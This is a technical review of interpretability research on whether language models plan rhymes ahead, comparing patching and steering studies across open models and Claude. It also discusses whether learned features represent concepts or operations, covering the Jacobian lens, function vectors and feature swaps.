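### Gemma-3-27B and the newline

Ma and Rui tested the last word and the newline separately in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the newline on average. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the newline than at the token after it. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Larger models therefore hold extra information about the rhyme at the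 newline.

To test whether the models use it, the researchers applied activation patching to five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. The two words had related meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced a model's state at one token with its state from the other prompt, and counted how often the couplet then rhymed with the other prompt's word. In one case, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright" and the second with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

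The table shows this rate for some of the models when the researchers replaced the state at every layer.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The last-word results need the same caution as before, because several of the published successes come from the first few layers, where replacing a word's state is almost the same as replacing the word. At the newline, replacing the state has a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B. Information about the rhyme can also be decoded there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing it makes almost no difference.

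Replacing Gemma-3-27B's state one layer at a time shows at which layer the rhyme begins to depend on the newline. In early layers, changing the last word's state redirected the rhyme, but changing the newline's did not. Around layer 30, this pattern reversed. At layer 33, replacing the newline's state redirected 63% of couplets, although the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Repeating the experiment with steering vectors redirected 85% to 95% in layers 30 to 40.

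The researchers traced most of this effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of them attend almost entirely to the last word. To isolate what the heads carry, the researchers changed only the last word's state and recorded the heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted these outputs into an otherwise normal run. This redirected 57% of couplets, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

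Replacing the outputs of MLP layers at the newline also had no effect. So the heads copy something about the last word to the newline, but there is no sign that the model then works out a particular rhyming word there, as Claude does. Copying the sound alone would explain the result.

The newline isn't necessary either. When Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the newline in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well, presumably by using the last word. It could also still rhyme when they blocked attention to the last word alone. It rhymed badly only when they blocked attention to both.

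All these patching prompts included the start of the second line, for example "and hoped that". Ma and Rui therefore tested what controls the rhyme, but not whether the newline affects how the line begins or whether the lead-in suits the ending.

### Features chosen for what they promote

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main tests used seven combinations of a model, a public cross-layer transcoder and a rhyme. In each, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for another word, one position at a time.

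Lindsey and colleagues found their features by starting from a word that Claude had written and tracing its causes. Without attribution graphs for these transcoders, Jacopin instead compared every feature's decoder vector with the model's vocabulary, kept the features that pointed most strongly to English words, and grouped them by rhyme. This search favours "say X" features, which promote tokens directly.

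A planned-word feature may not pass such a test. If a feature at the newline strongly promoted "rabbit" as the next token, the model would probably start the line with "rabbit". To be useful at the newline, the feature has to act mainly through later computation. Claude's "green" feature fit this pattern, since it changed the line's ending from the newline but had no effect just before the final word. A search through decoder vectors could easily miss such a feature.

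Jacopin got the opposite result. The first prompts ended just before the rhyming word, and steering worked only at the end of the prompt or, in one combination, one token earlier. In Gemma 2 2B, steering there raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 48%, while steering at the newlines did nothing. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

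In the next experiment, the prompt ended at a newline and the model had to write the whole next line. When Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B at that newline, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but it never came first without steering. The line usually kept the original rhyme, here "-out", as in "Around the beach he soon found out". Results were similar for Llama 3.2 1B, where the injected word opened 470 of 540 lines.

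Steering didn't clearly change the rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The number of lines that ended in the rhyme group of the injected word, "around", rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines ended in "around" itself. Among lines that didn't contain the word at all, the number fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the original count didn't show a clear change either.

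Jacopin also searched for planned words by examining every feature active at the newlines. Features that promoted the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. But this search also relied on decoder vectors to classify features, so it could have missed the same ones.

Activation patching avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on finding features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the newline's state in one with that from the other, at every layer. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. Only 11 of 1,260 lines used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance.

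The test is limited because the model rhymes unreliably on these prompts. Without patching, it matched the third line in only 357 cases, or 28%. Even if the newline had fully controlled the rhyme, patching could probably have redirected only about that many lines, but that is still far more than the 11 it did redirect. The two newline states differed slightly, so the model had some information there about the preceding word but apparently didn't use it for the rhyme. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in most of their models.

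### How this revises the "prolepsis" claim

The new results also undercut an earlier claim to have replicated the Claude finding. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), first released in April, reported a "planning site" in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The main evidence was that steering had a large effect at only one position. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it.

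That position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. In a correction added in July, Jacopin acknowledged that this is not the position found in Claude, and that steering at the newline has no effect in these models. The correction also withdrew some reported feature activations, because the code had read the model's state after the MLP layer instead of before it. With the error fixed, three rhyme features reported as active at the final token were inactive. The steering results didn't depend on the withdrawn activations.

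The experiments from September weaken the remaining claim as well. When Jacopin injected random features in place of the chosen ones, most of them also had their greatest effect at the final token, though that effect was much smaller. The random features never raised their own top word above a probability of 0.3%, compared with 48% and 85% for the chosen features in the two successful combinations. The size of the effect therefore depends on the feature, but its position doesn't show where the model commits to a rhyme, because a feature that promotes a word can affect the output most directly at the final token.

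The April version also concluded that planning is invisible without a cross-layer transcoder, because six other methods had failed to redirect the rhyme. Jacopin now limits this claim to those six methods. They may have failed mainly because of where they were applied, since most of them changed the model's state at the final token. Maar and colleagues applied a simple steering vector at the end of the first line and redirected rhymes in all 23 of their models.

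Jacopin later tried this kind of steering on three models. Jacopin reports reproducing their main result on Llama 3.2 3B, where steering cut the rhyming rate from 60% to 30%, but in Gemma 2 2B it raised the rate. Jacopin concludes that these steering vectors can shift a model's rhyming but can't control which word it writes. The vectors also differ greatly in length between models, so the same multiplier disturbs some models much more than others, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

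### Scale, transcoders or improvisation

The table compares the four sets of experiments.

| Researchers | Models | Method | Where it changed the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from 1B to 32B | Add a difference of averages | Last word in all; newline clearly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, from 0.6B to 14B | Swap features for sounds | End of the first line, mainly in the 8B and 14B models |
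| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6B to 70B | Replace the internal state | Last word in all but the smallest Qwen3 models; newline only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | 4, from 0.6B to 2.6B | Steer features; replace the state in one model | Just before the rhyme in two of seven combinations; never at the newline |

Model size partly explains the difference from Claude. Only the largest Gemma-3 model uses the newline, and Hanna and Ameisen found more signs of planning in larger models. Jacopin tested only small models and estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than those.

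However, size doesn't predict which of the open models use the newline. Gemma 2 9B does, but Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times larger, doesn't. Depth doesn't predict it either, since the Llama model has 80 layers and Gemma-3-27B, which does use the newline, has 62. Something else in the design or training of the Gemma models must matter, but probably not instruction tuning, because Maar and colleagues could also steer the base versions of both Gemma models at the newline.

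How a model is trained could still help explain why Claude plans further ahead. During ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each next word of an existing text, so it never has to continue from its own poor lead-in. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may put more pressure on it to plan, though none of the four groups tested this.

Poor transcoders can explain some of the failures. In Jacopin's first experiment, the largest effect of steering, relative to the word's original probability, varied by a factor of more than a million between combinations of model and transcoder, and the differences depended more on the transcoder than on the model. In one Qwen3 model, injecting a different feature increased the effect from 3.5 times the original probability to 33,860 times. A weak result from one transcoder and one feature is therefore weak evidence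 about the model. But patching, which doesn't use a transcoder, showed no clear use of the newline in Gemma 2 2B or in 13 of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tested.

For most of these models, improvisation is the best explanation. Jacopin cautiously infers it from failing to find a plan. The Qwen-3 graphs add positive evidence, because they show how a model can find its rhyme by looking back when it is near the end of the line. But under strict improvisation, the rhyme would not affect the words leading up to it, and the regeneration tests and the "in the night" features suggest that models sometimes prepare a few words ahead.

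Gemma-3-27B is the strongest candidate for longer-range planning. It uses rhyme information at the newline, and steering there can affect its choice between two words that both rhyme. None of the four groups looked for word-specific features at that position, so it isn't yet clear whether the model has a counterpart to Claude's "rabbit" feature.

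## The case for calling them concepts

A "rabbit" feature that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to end a line with "rabbit" may simply represent rabbits, even though it is natural to describe the feature by that effect. The model may be using that representation to plan the line. On this view, a feature stands for a thing or a kind of thing, and writing the thing's name is only one of the feature's uses.

"Concept" here means a representation that a model can reuse, with the same meaning, across different tasks. A feature qualifies only if it is active in tasks that call for different outputs. It must also affect what the model does in those tasks, since models don't always use the information they hold. The definition doesn't require a model to understand rabbits in any richer sense.

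### Planned words outside poems

Planned-word features do well on the first part of this test. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used to steer couplets also activates on the written word in various contexts, including when it is misspelled. A misspelled word usually has different tokens, so the feature can't just be detecting one token.

Hanna and Ameisen say much the same about Qwen-3. Features for planned words such as "accountant" appear to represent the word whether or not the model is planning. This judgement comes from inspecting the features, and neither team reports how many planned-word features behave this way. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search was also biased towards such features, because a feature could qualify if the planned word appeared in the texts that activated it most. However, they found similar features when they searched by hand.

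There is less evidence about how the model uses these features. The "accountant" features help the model choose "an", and steering with features of this kind in an unrelated story often produces the noun. Claude's "rabbit" features help produce both a comparison and the last word of the line. Each feature therefore has more than one effect, but all of them help produce the same word. Lindsey and colleagues don't say what the "green" feature does when the model has only read "green".

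It is also unclear whether these features represent things or words. One of Claude's steered lines ended in "timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal. But the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word, since "accountant" and "bookkeeper" name similar jobs but take different articles. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, a separate "say acc" group of features promotes the start of the word, so the "accountant" features might represent the profession.

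The failed Spanish experiment fits this reading, since a concept of an octopus would be little help in choosing between "el" and "la".

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a clearer case of reuse across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the groups they classed as multilingual were active on all three prompts. They then replaced the features for smallness with features for heat taken from an English prompt about "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. These features represent a word in the question, not a planned word, but they pass both parts of the test because the same content led to a different output in each language.

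### Reading out words with the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for concepts without a transcoder. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also used it to audit models.

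A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final residual stream at position $t'$, which may be the same position or a later one. The researchers average it:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t' \geq t}{\operatorname{mean}}\;\frac{\partial\, x^{(p)}_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial\, x^{(p)}_{\ell}(t)}$$

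The average covers the starting positions $t$, the positions $t'$ from each one onwards, and 1,000 prompts $p$ resembling pretraining text. To read an internal state $x$ at layer $\ell$, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual output steps:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. In Section 1, the direct effect of a feature on token $v$ depended on $d_i \cdot u_v$. The corresponding quantity here is $u_v \cdot (J_\ell d_i)$, which also includes effects that pass through later layers and reach later positions. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which omits those effects.

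Averaging separates a representation's general tendency from its effect on one prompt. If the question is about a capital city, a representation of France may raise the probability of "Paris". Such specific effects should matter less over many unrelated prompts, leaving the tendency to make the model say "France" if an occasion arises. Each token has its own lens vector at each layer, and researchers can add, remove or swap these vectors.

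Gurnee and colleagues argue that the words they find are neither just copies of the input nor predictions of the next token. They compared their Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's output. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. But it was the best at recovering intermediate words on six sets of prompts, where the word was absent from the prompt and differed from the predicted output.

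One example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8". When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer changed to "6".

The word "pure" matters in their claim about echoes. In another experiment, they told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, and the target often appeared in the lens. For two of the three kinds of task, just mentioning the target in the prompt had almost the same effect. So a word may appear in the readout because the model read it earlier. The spider example avoids this problem, and the swap shows that the model uses the word.

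### One country, several questions

The most direct test of reuse is to make the same swap in prompts about different facts. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts about France, including its capital, language and continent, and replaced the "France" vector with the one for "China". The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

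The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four items and four kinds of question in each category. Swapping each item for every other item in its category gave 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new item ranked first in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number to 101, or 53%.

The reuse is real but far from universal. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They failed most often where the original item's vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not line up with the vectors for single tokens. In the second case, the failures reflect a limitation of the lens.

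The model seems to use the intermediate item before it has worked out the answer. The researchers tested this on 50 two-step questions, where swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate item, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. If the vector for "ant" already contained the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

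In a couplet by Sonnet 4.5, replacing the lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light" also changed the planned ending, from "coming fight" to "morning light". The vector for a planned word is thus the same kind of object as the vector for a country in a factual question.

Another experiment shows how such a vector differs from a "say X" feature. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and injected the "lightning" vector while it was reading this message. In its reply, the model didn't write "lightning" until it reported the thought. By contrast, when Jacopin injected a feature chosen for promoting "around" at a newline in Gemma 2 2B, the model nearly always wrote "around" immediately. The models and methods differ, but the contrast is what the concept view predicts, since a concept can be active without making the model say its name.

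### What the swaps leave unchanged

Reuse has limits even where the lens works well. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, without naming the language, and then replaced the vector for the language's name with that of another language. The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
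|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for every kind of task, but it affected only the tasks that required naming the language or reasoning about it. The model must have used some other representation of Spanish to continue the passage.

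The lens may therefore capture only part of what a model represents about a thing. To examine this, the researchers recorded the model's state after "Tell me about" requests for various items, then split each item's representation into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. These trials asked the model to name an item it had thought of, so they favour whichever part is easiest to put into words. A model can apparently hold the same content in several forms, only some of which pass the reuse test.

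### Is each word a separate concept?

Gurnee and colleagues borrow their framework from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many separate processes in the brain can use it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the findings but question how the researchers count concepts. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. Dehaene and Naccache object that the method extracts output tokens, which often overlap in meaning, so several of them may be aspects of a single object or scene.

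Further experiments support the objection. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one point, and one or two in any single layer.

A vector labelled "whale" may therefore be active because the model is representing sea life in general, not whales specifically. Conversely, the lens has no exact label for "photosynthesis", because the word takes several tokens. The closest available label is the fragment "phot".

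The objection counts against treating each vector as a separate concept. It is less of a problem for the claim of reuse, because the country swaps changed the answers to ones that fitted the new country. But it matters for planned words, because finding "night" in a readout at a newline wouldn't show that the model has chosen that word. The model might only be representing darkness. An experimenter would have to show that the swap selects one word over others with related meanings.

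### Where the view fails: "say Austin"

The "say Austin" features also concern a single word, but they are active where "Austin" is likely to come next, and their known effect is to raise its logit. A concept of Austin should also be active when the model reads that someone has moved there, and should help answer questions about the city's river or university. In those cases "Austin" isn't the next word, and the Dallas experiments give no evidence that the "say Austin" features would be active.

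The group's landmarks feature may well represent a concept, and a defender of the concept view could cite it, but the concept is of the landmarks rather than of Austin.

The defender could also argue that "the next word is Austin" is a content that recurs in many different texts. But every interpretable feature recurs in some set of texts, so by this argument they would all be concepts, and calling a feature a concept would not distinguish it from any other interpretable feature. The texts in which the "say 'dag'" feature recurs need to share little beyond the next token.

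The multilingual "say large" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are one intermediate case. When the model produces the opposite of "small", they promote words for "large" in several languages, with stronger direct effects on the English words. In French or Chinese, the model relies more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language. The "say large" features resemble concepts in that their X is a meaning, but their only known use is to help produce the next word.

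A feature's depth in the network roughly indicates whether it is likely to fail the test. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In the last few layers, the content switches to predictions of the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues call the representations there "motor" representations. The "say Austin" neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama fit this pattern, since they are in the last two of its 32 layers. But Gurnee and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to set the boundary, and next-token predictions sometimes also appear in the middle layers.

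The concept view thus fits planned-word features well but late "say X" features poorly. It also fits the "say a capital" features poorly, even though the corresponding neurons in Llama come earlier. Claude 3.5 Haiku could use these features for a state, a province or a former empire, but always to write a capital next, and separate "capital" features represent the idea of a capital city.

### Content and role

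Many disagreements about labels come from confusing a feature's content, which is what it represents wherever it is active, with its role, which is what it contributes on a particular prompt.

One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example activates on text about law and government in Texas. Law has no bearing on the question, so the feature only helps identify the state. On a prompt about Texan courts, the same feature could matter for its connection with law. Lindsey and colleagues note that a feature can keep a consistent meaning while different facets of that meaning matter on different prompts.

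Published diagrams usually group features by role. For example, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. This is reasonable for explaining one answer about basketball, but the group's label would badly mislead anyone who took it as the feature's content.

A feature that pushes a model to say something can also have other roles. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the sum 4 + 5 push the model to say "9" by default. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", they also feed later features that use 9 as an intermediate step, and the model correctly answers "27".

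The same distinction applies to the label "planned-word feature". "Rabbit" names the feature's content, which should stay the same when the feature is active in a text about pets. "Planned" describes its role, which depends on the feature being active at the newline and affecting the words that follow. The texts that activate a feature are evidence of its content, but they can't show that it serves as a plan on a given prompt.

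The vector for a concept can even help the model avoid writing the word for it. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Claude then had to either name the implied concept or give another from the same category. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector for the implied concept from late layers, the model became less likely to write that word under either instruction. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected naming, but when the model was supposed to give a different concept, it wrote the implied one about five times as often.

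In those earlier layers, the representation of France helps the model not to say "France", so "say France" would be the wrong label for it. But the lens uses a different vector for the word at each layer, so the early and late vectors may be two different representations with the same name.

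## The case for calling them operations

"Say a capital" doesn't fit the term "concept" well because its known use is to help the model get from a place to a word. Such a feature may be better described as a step of computation whose result depends on what it acts on, like the plus sign in a sum.

An operation here is something whose result depends on its argument, the item it acts on. "Capital of" is an operation because it gives Austin for Texas and Sacramento for California. To test whether a feature is an operation, an experimenter can leave the feature unchanged, change the argument, and see whether the result changes to match. If it does, the feature may be performing the operation, or it may only be triggering a computation elsewhere in the model.

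### Antonyms and synonyms

The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the clearest candidates for operations. Lindsey and colleagues divide the task of finding the opposite of "small" into an operation (antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. In English, French and Chinese, they could change each part without changing the other two.

| Part changed | Features replaced | Answer |
|---|---|---|
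| Operation | antonym by synonym, in middle layers | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | smallness by heat, in early layers | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | one language by another, in the first few layers | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The antonym features pass the argument test in the second row. They stayed the same when the operand changed, and the answer changed to fit the new operand.

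In the first row, the synonym features came from an English prompt. The researchers applied them at six times their natural activation, but about four times was enough in every language, which suggests that the three languages share a mechanism.

Synonym features are not simply antonym features with the sign reversed. All the dot products between the two groups' encoder vectors are positive, so they tend to respond to similar contexts. Their decoder vectors are not opposites either, since the lowest dot product between them is only slightly negative.

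### Adding 6 and 9

A second candidate comes from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum along one path and computes its last digit along another. The second path includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This feature activates features for a sum ending in 5, and the two paths together give 95.

The same feature is active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation starts at minute 6, and the previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.

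The 6 + 9 feature also helps the model date a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that also appear in simple sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

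This is good evidence that the model reuses a step of arithmetic in very different texts, but the feature fails the argument test. It covers one pair of endings and always contributes the same result, "ends in 5", so the model needs a different feature to add 7 and 9. The 6 + 9 feature is one entry in an addition table, and only the table as a whole performs addition. The change to 1998 came from swapping one entry for another, not from giving the same feature a new argument.

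### Function vectors

The idea that a model can represent an operation as a vector is older than attribution graphs. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used few-shot prompts to investigate which attention heads carry information about a task. These prompts show a model several examples of the task, such as "hot" followed by "cold", and then a new word.

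They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, inserted one head's average output, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

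$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads, and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$.

The researchers added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the model got right when the prompt contained ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 68% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

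A function vector passes the argument test, since the same vector gives a suitable result for each different word. But Todd and colleagues argue that it triggers the task rather than performing it. Adding the vector in late layers has almost no effect, so it must depend on computation in the layers that follow.

They also prove that adding a fixed vector to a word's representation can't by itself produce antonyms. Suppose it could, with a vector $v$:

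$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ is zero and the two words are the same. Something after the addition must treat "big" and "small" differently.

Capitals are a different case. When the researchers projected the country–capital vector onto the vocabulary, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, much like those of a "say a capital" feature. The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The researchers also built substitute vectors that matched each original only on its top 100 tokens. The capitals substitute scored 58%, compared with 83% for the original, although its results varied a lot between runs. The antonym substitute scored 5%, compared with 48%. Promoting a list of likely answers therefore seems to explain much of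 how the model names capitals, but almost nothing of how it finds opposites.

Later work sharpens the contrast with "say X" features. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering with the difference between a model's average states with and without examples. Some of these vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time but projected onto an incoherent list of tokens, whereas a "say X" feature should have X among its top tokens. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answer usually became readable only in layers 28 to 32. Steering also worked best on tasks that the model could already do fairly well unaided, which fits the view that the vectors trigger existing abilities.

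Single features can have a similar effect. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) breaks down task vectors, a closely related construction, into sparse autoencoder features of the small model Gemma 1 2B. It identifies "task-execution" features that are most active just before the model completes a task. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Steering with one of these features usually improved predictions on a single task or a few related ones, such as translations.

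Other researchers build function vectors differently. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes one for each prompt instead of averaging over many, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses the difference between a head's output on a task and its average output on general text. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to models that process images as well as text.

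### The fixed-direction argument

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that their antonym and synonym features can be understood as function vectors. It is tempting to say the same of "say a capital", but there is a simple argument against calling any single transcoder feature an operation:

1. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction. Its contribution is $a_i d_i$, where the input determines the activation $a_i$ but not the decoder vector $d_i$.
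2. The effect of an operation has to vary with its argument. "Capital of" must lead to Austin for Texas and to Sacramento for California.
3. So one transcoder feature can't be an operation by itself, although a circuit of several features can perform one.

The first premise is true by construction, even for a cross-layer transcoder, where the same activation scales all of a feature's decoder vectors.

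While a transcoder feature is active, it acts on its input $x$ like the rank-one matrix $W = d\,e^{\top}$, apart from a constant. A result in Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, shows how restrictive this is. Every output of $W$ is a multiple of $d$. If $W$ turns a nonzero vector $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, then both are multiples of $d$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice gives $c^2 x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1. So $W$ can exchange a vector only with itself or its negative.

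The researchers suspect that a task vector works like a single example in the prompt and so has the same limit. To test this, they gave Llama-7B tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case. Task vectors were 91% and 99% accurate on the two directions separately, but only 55% on the combined task, where guessing the case would give about 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, the model got everything right. Task vectors did better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), as expected if an antonym is roughly a word's vector with the sign reversed. The proof is for a simplified transformer, so its agreement with the Llama results is only suggestive. A transcoder feature is even more limited, because its activation can't be negative and so it can't reverse the sign in both directions.

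The second premise is easier to dispute. Adding a fixed vector is also a function, since $x + d$ depends on $x$. If adding a "capital" direction to a representation of Texas gave Austin, and adding it to one of California gave Sacramento, the same feature would have turned each state into its capital. But this works only if the representation of Texas already favours Austin over other capitals, so the feature helps to select the answer but doesn't supply it. And if adding a vector is enough to make a feature an operation, every feature is one, and an auditor learns nothing about a feature from the label.

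### Selecting a capital by addition

A made-up example shows how much selection alone can do. Suppose "say a capital" adds 2 to the logit of every capital, and "Texas" adds 2 to the logit of everything Texan.

| Candidate | From "say a capital" | From "Texas" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Sacramento | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Houston | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| located | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Austin wins because it is the only candidate that both features promote. If "California" replaces "Texas", Sacramento wins with a total of 4 for the same reason. "Say a capital" makes exactly the same contribution both times, so addition alone selects the answer, even though the model appears to have applied the function "capital of" to a new argument. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which range from California to the Byzantine Empire, therefore don't show by themselves that "say a capital" is an operation.

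Real models do something similar. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how the open model Pythia-2.8B completes simple statements of fact. Some attention heads attend to the relation, such as "has the capital city", and promote many capitals, mostly regardless of the country in the prompt. Others attend to the subject and promote facts about it, regardless of the relation. One promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. The MLP layers also promote the whole class of possible answers. Each contribution is unreliable alone, but their sum favours the right answer.

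The division isn't strict, because some heads attend to both the subject and the relation, and these often favour the correct answer. Early results also suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore rely less on plain addition than Pythia does.

Addition also helps little with antonyms, because they don't form a fixed class. Even a feature that promoted words about size would favour "tiny" as well as "large".

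### How thresholds and attention add the dependence

A defender of the operation view can accept that a feature writes the same direction every time, but reply that later parts of the model may respond to it differently depending on the operation's argument.

Activation thresholds are one way this can happen. To extend the invented example, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1 from "say a capital" and 1 from "Texas", and is active only when its input exceeds 1.5, so both must be active. A "say Sacramento" feature depends on "say a capital" and "California" in the same way. "Say a capital" now helps to activate a different feature for each state, so its total effect depends on the argument. The Dallas graph has this layout, since "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed the "say Austin" features.

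But this circuit needs a separate feature for each capital, just as the addition table needs one for each pair of digits. The whole set of features performs the operation, and "say a capital" is one of its inputs. To find out how much the thresholds matter, an experimenter could freeze the later features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "a" and "an", and then restore "say a capital". If Austin still ranks ahead of Houston, addition is enough to explain the ranking.

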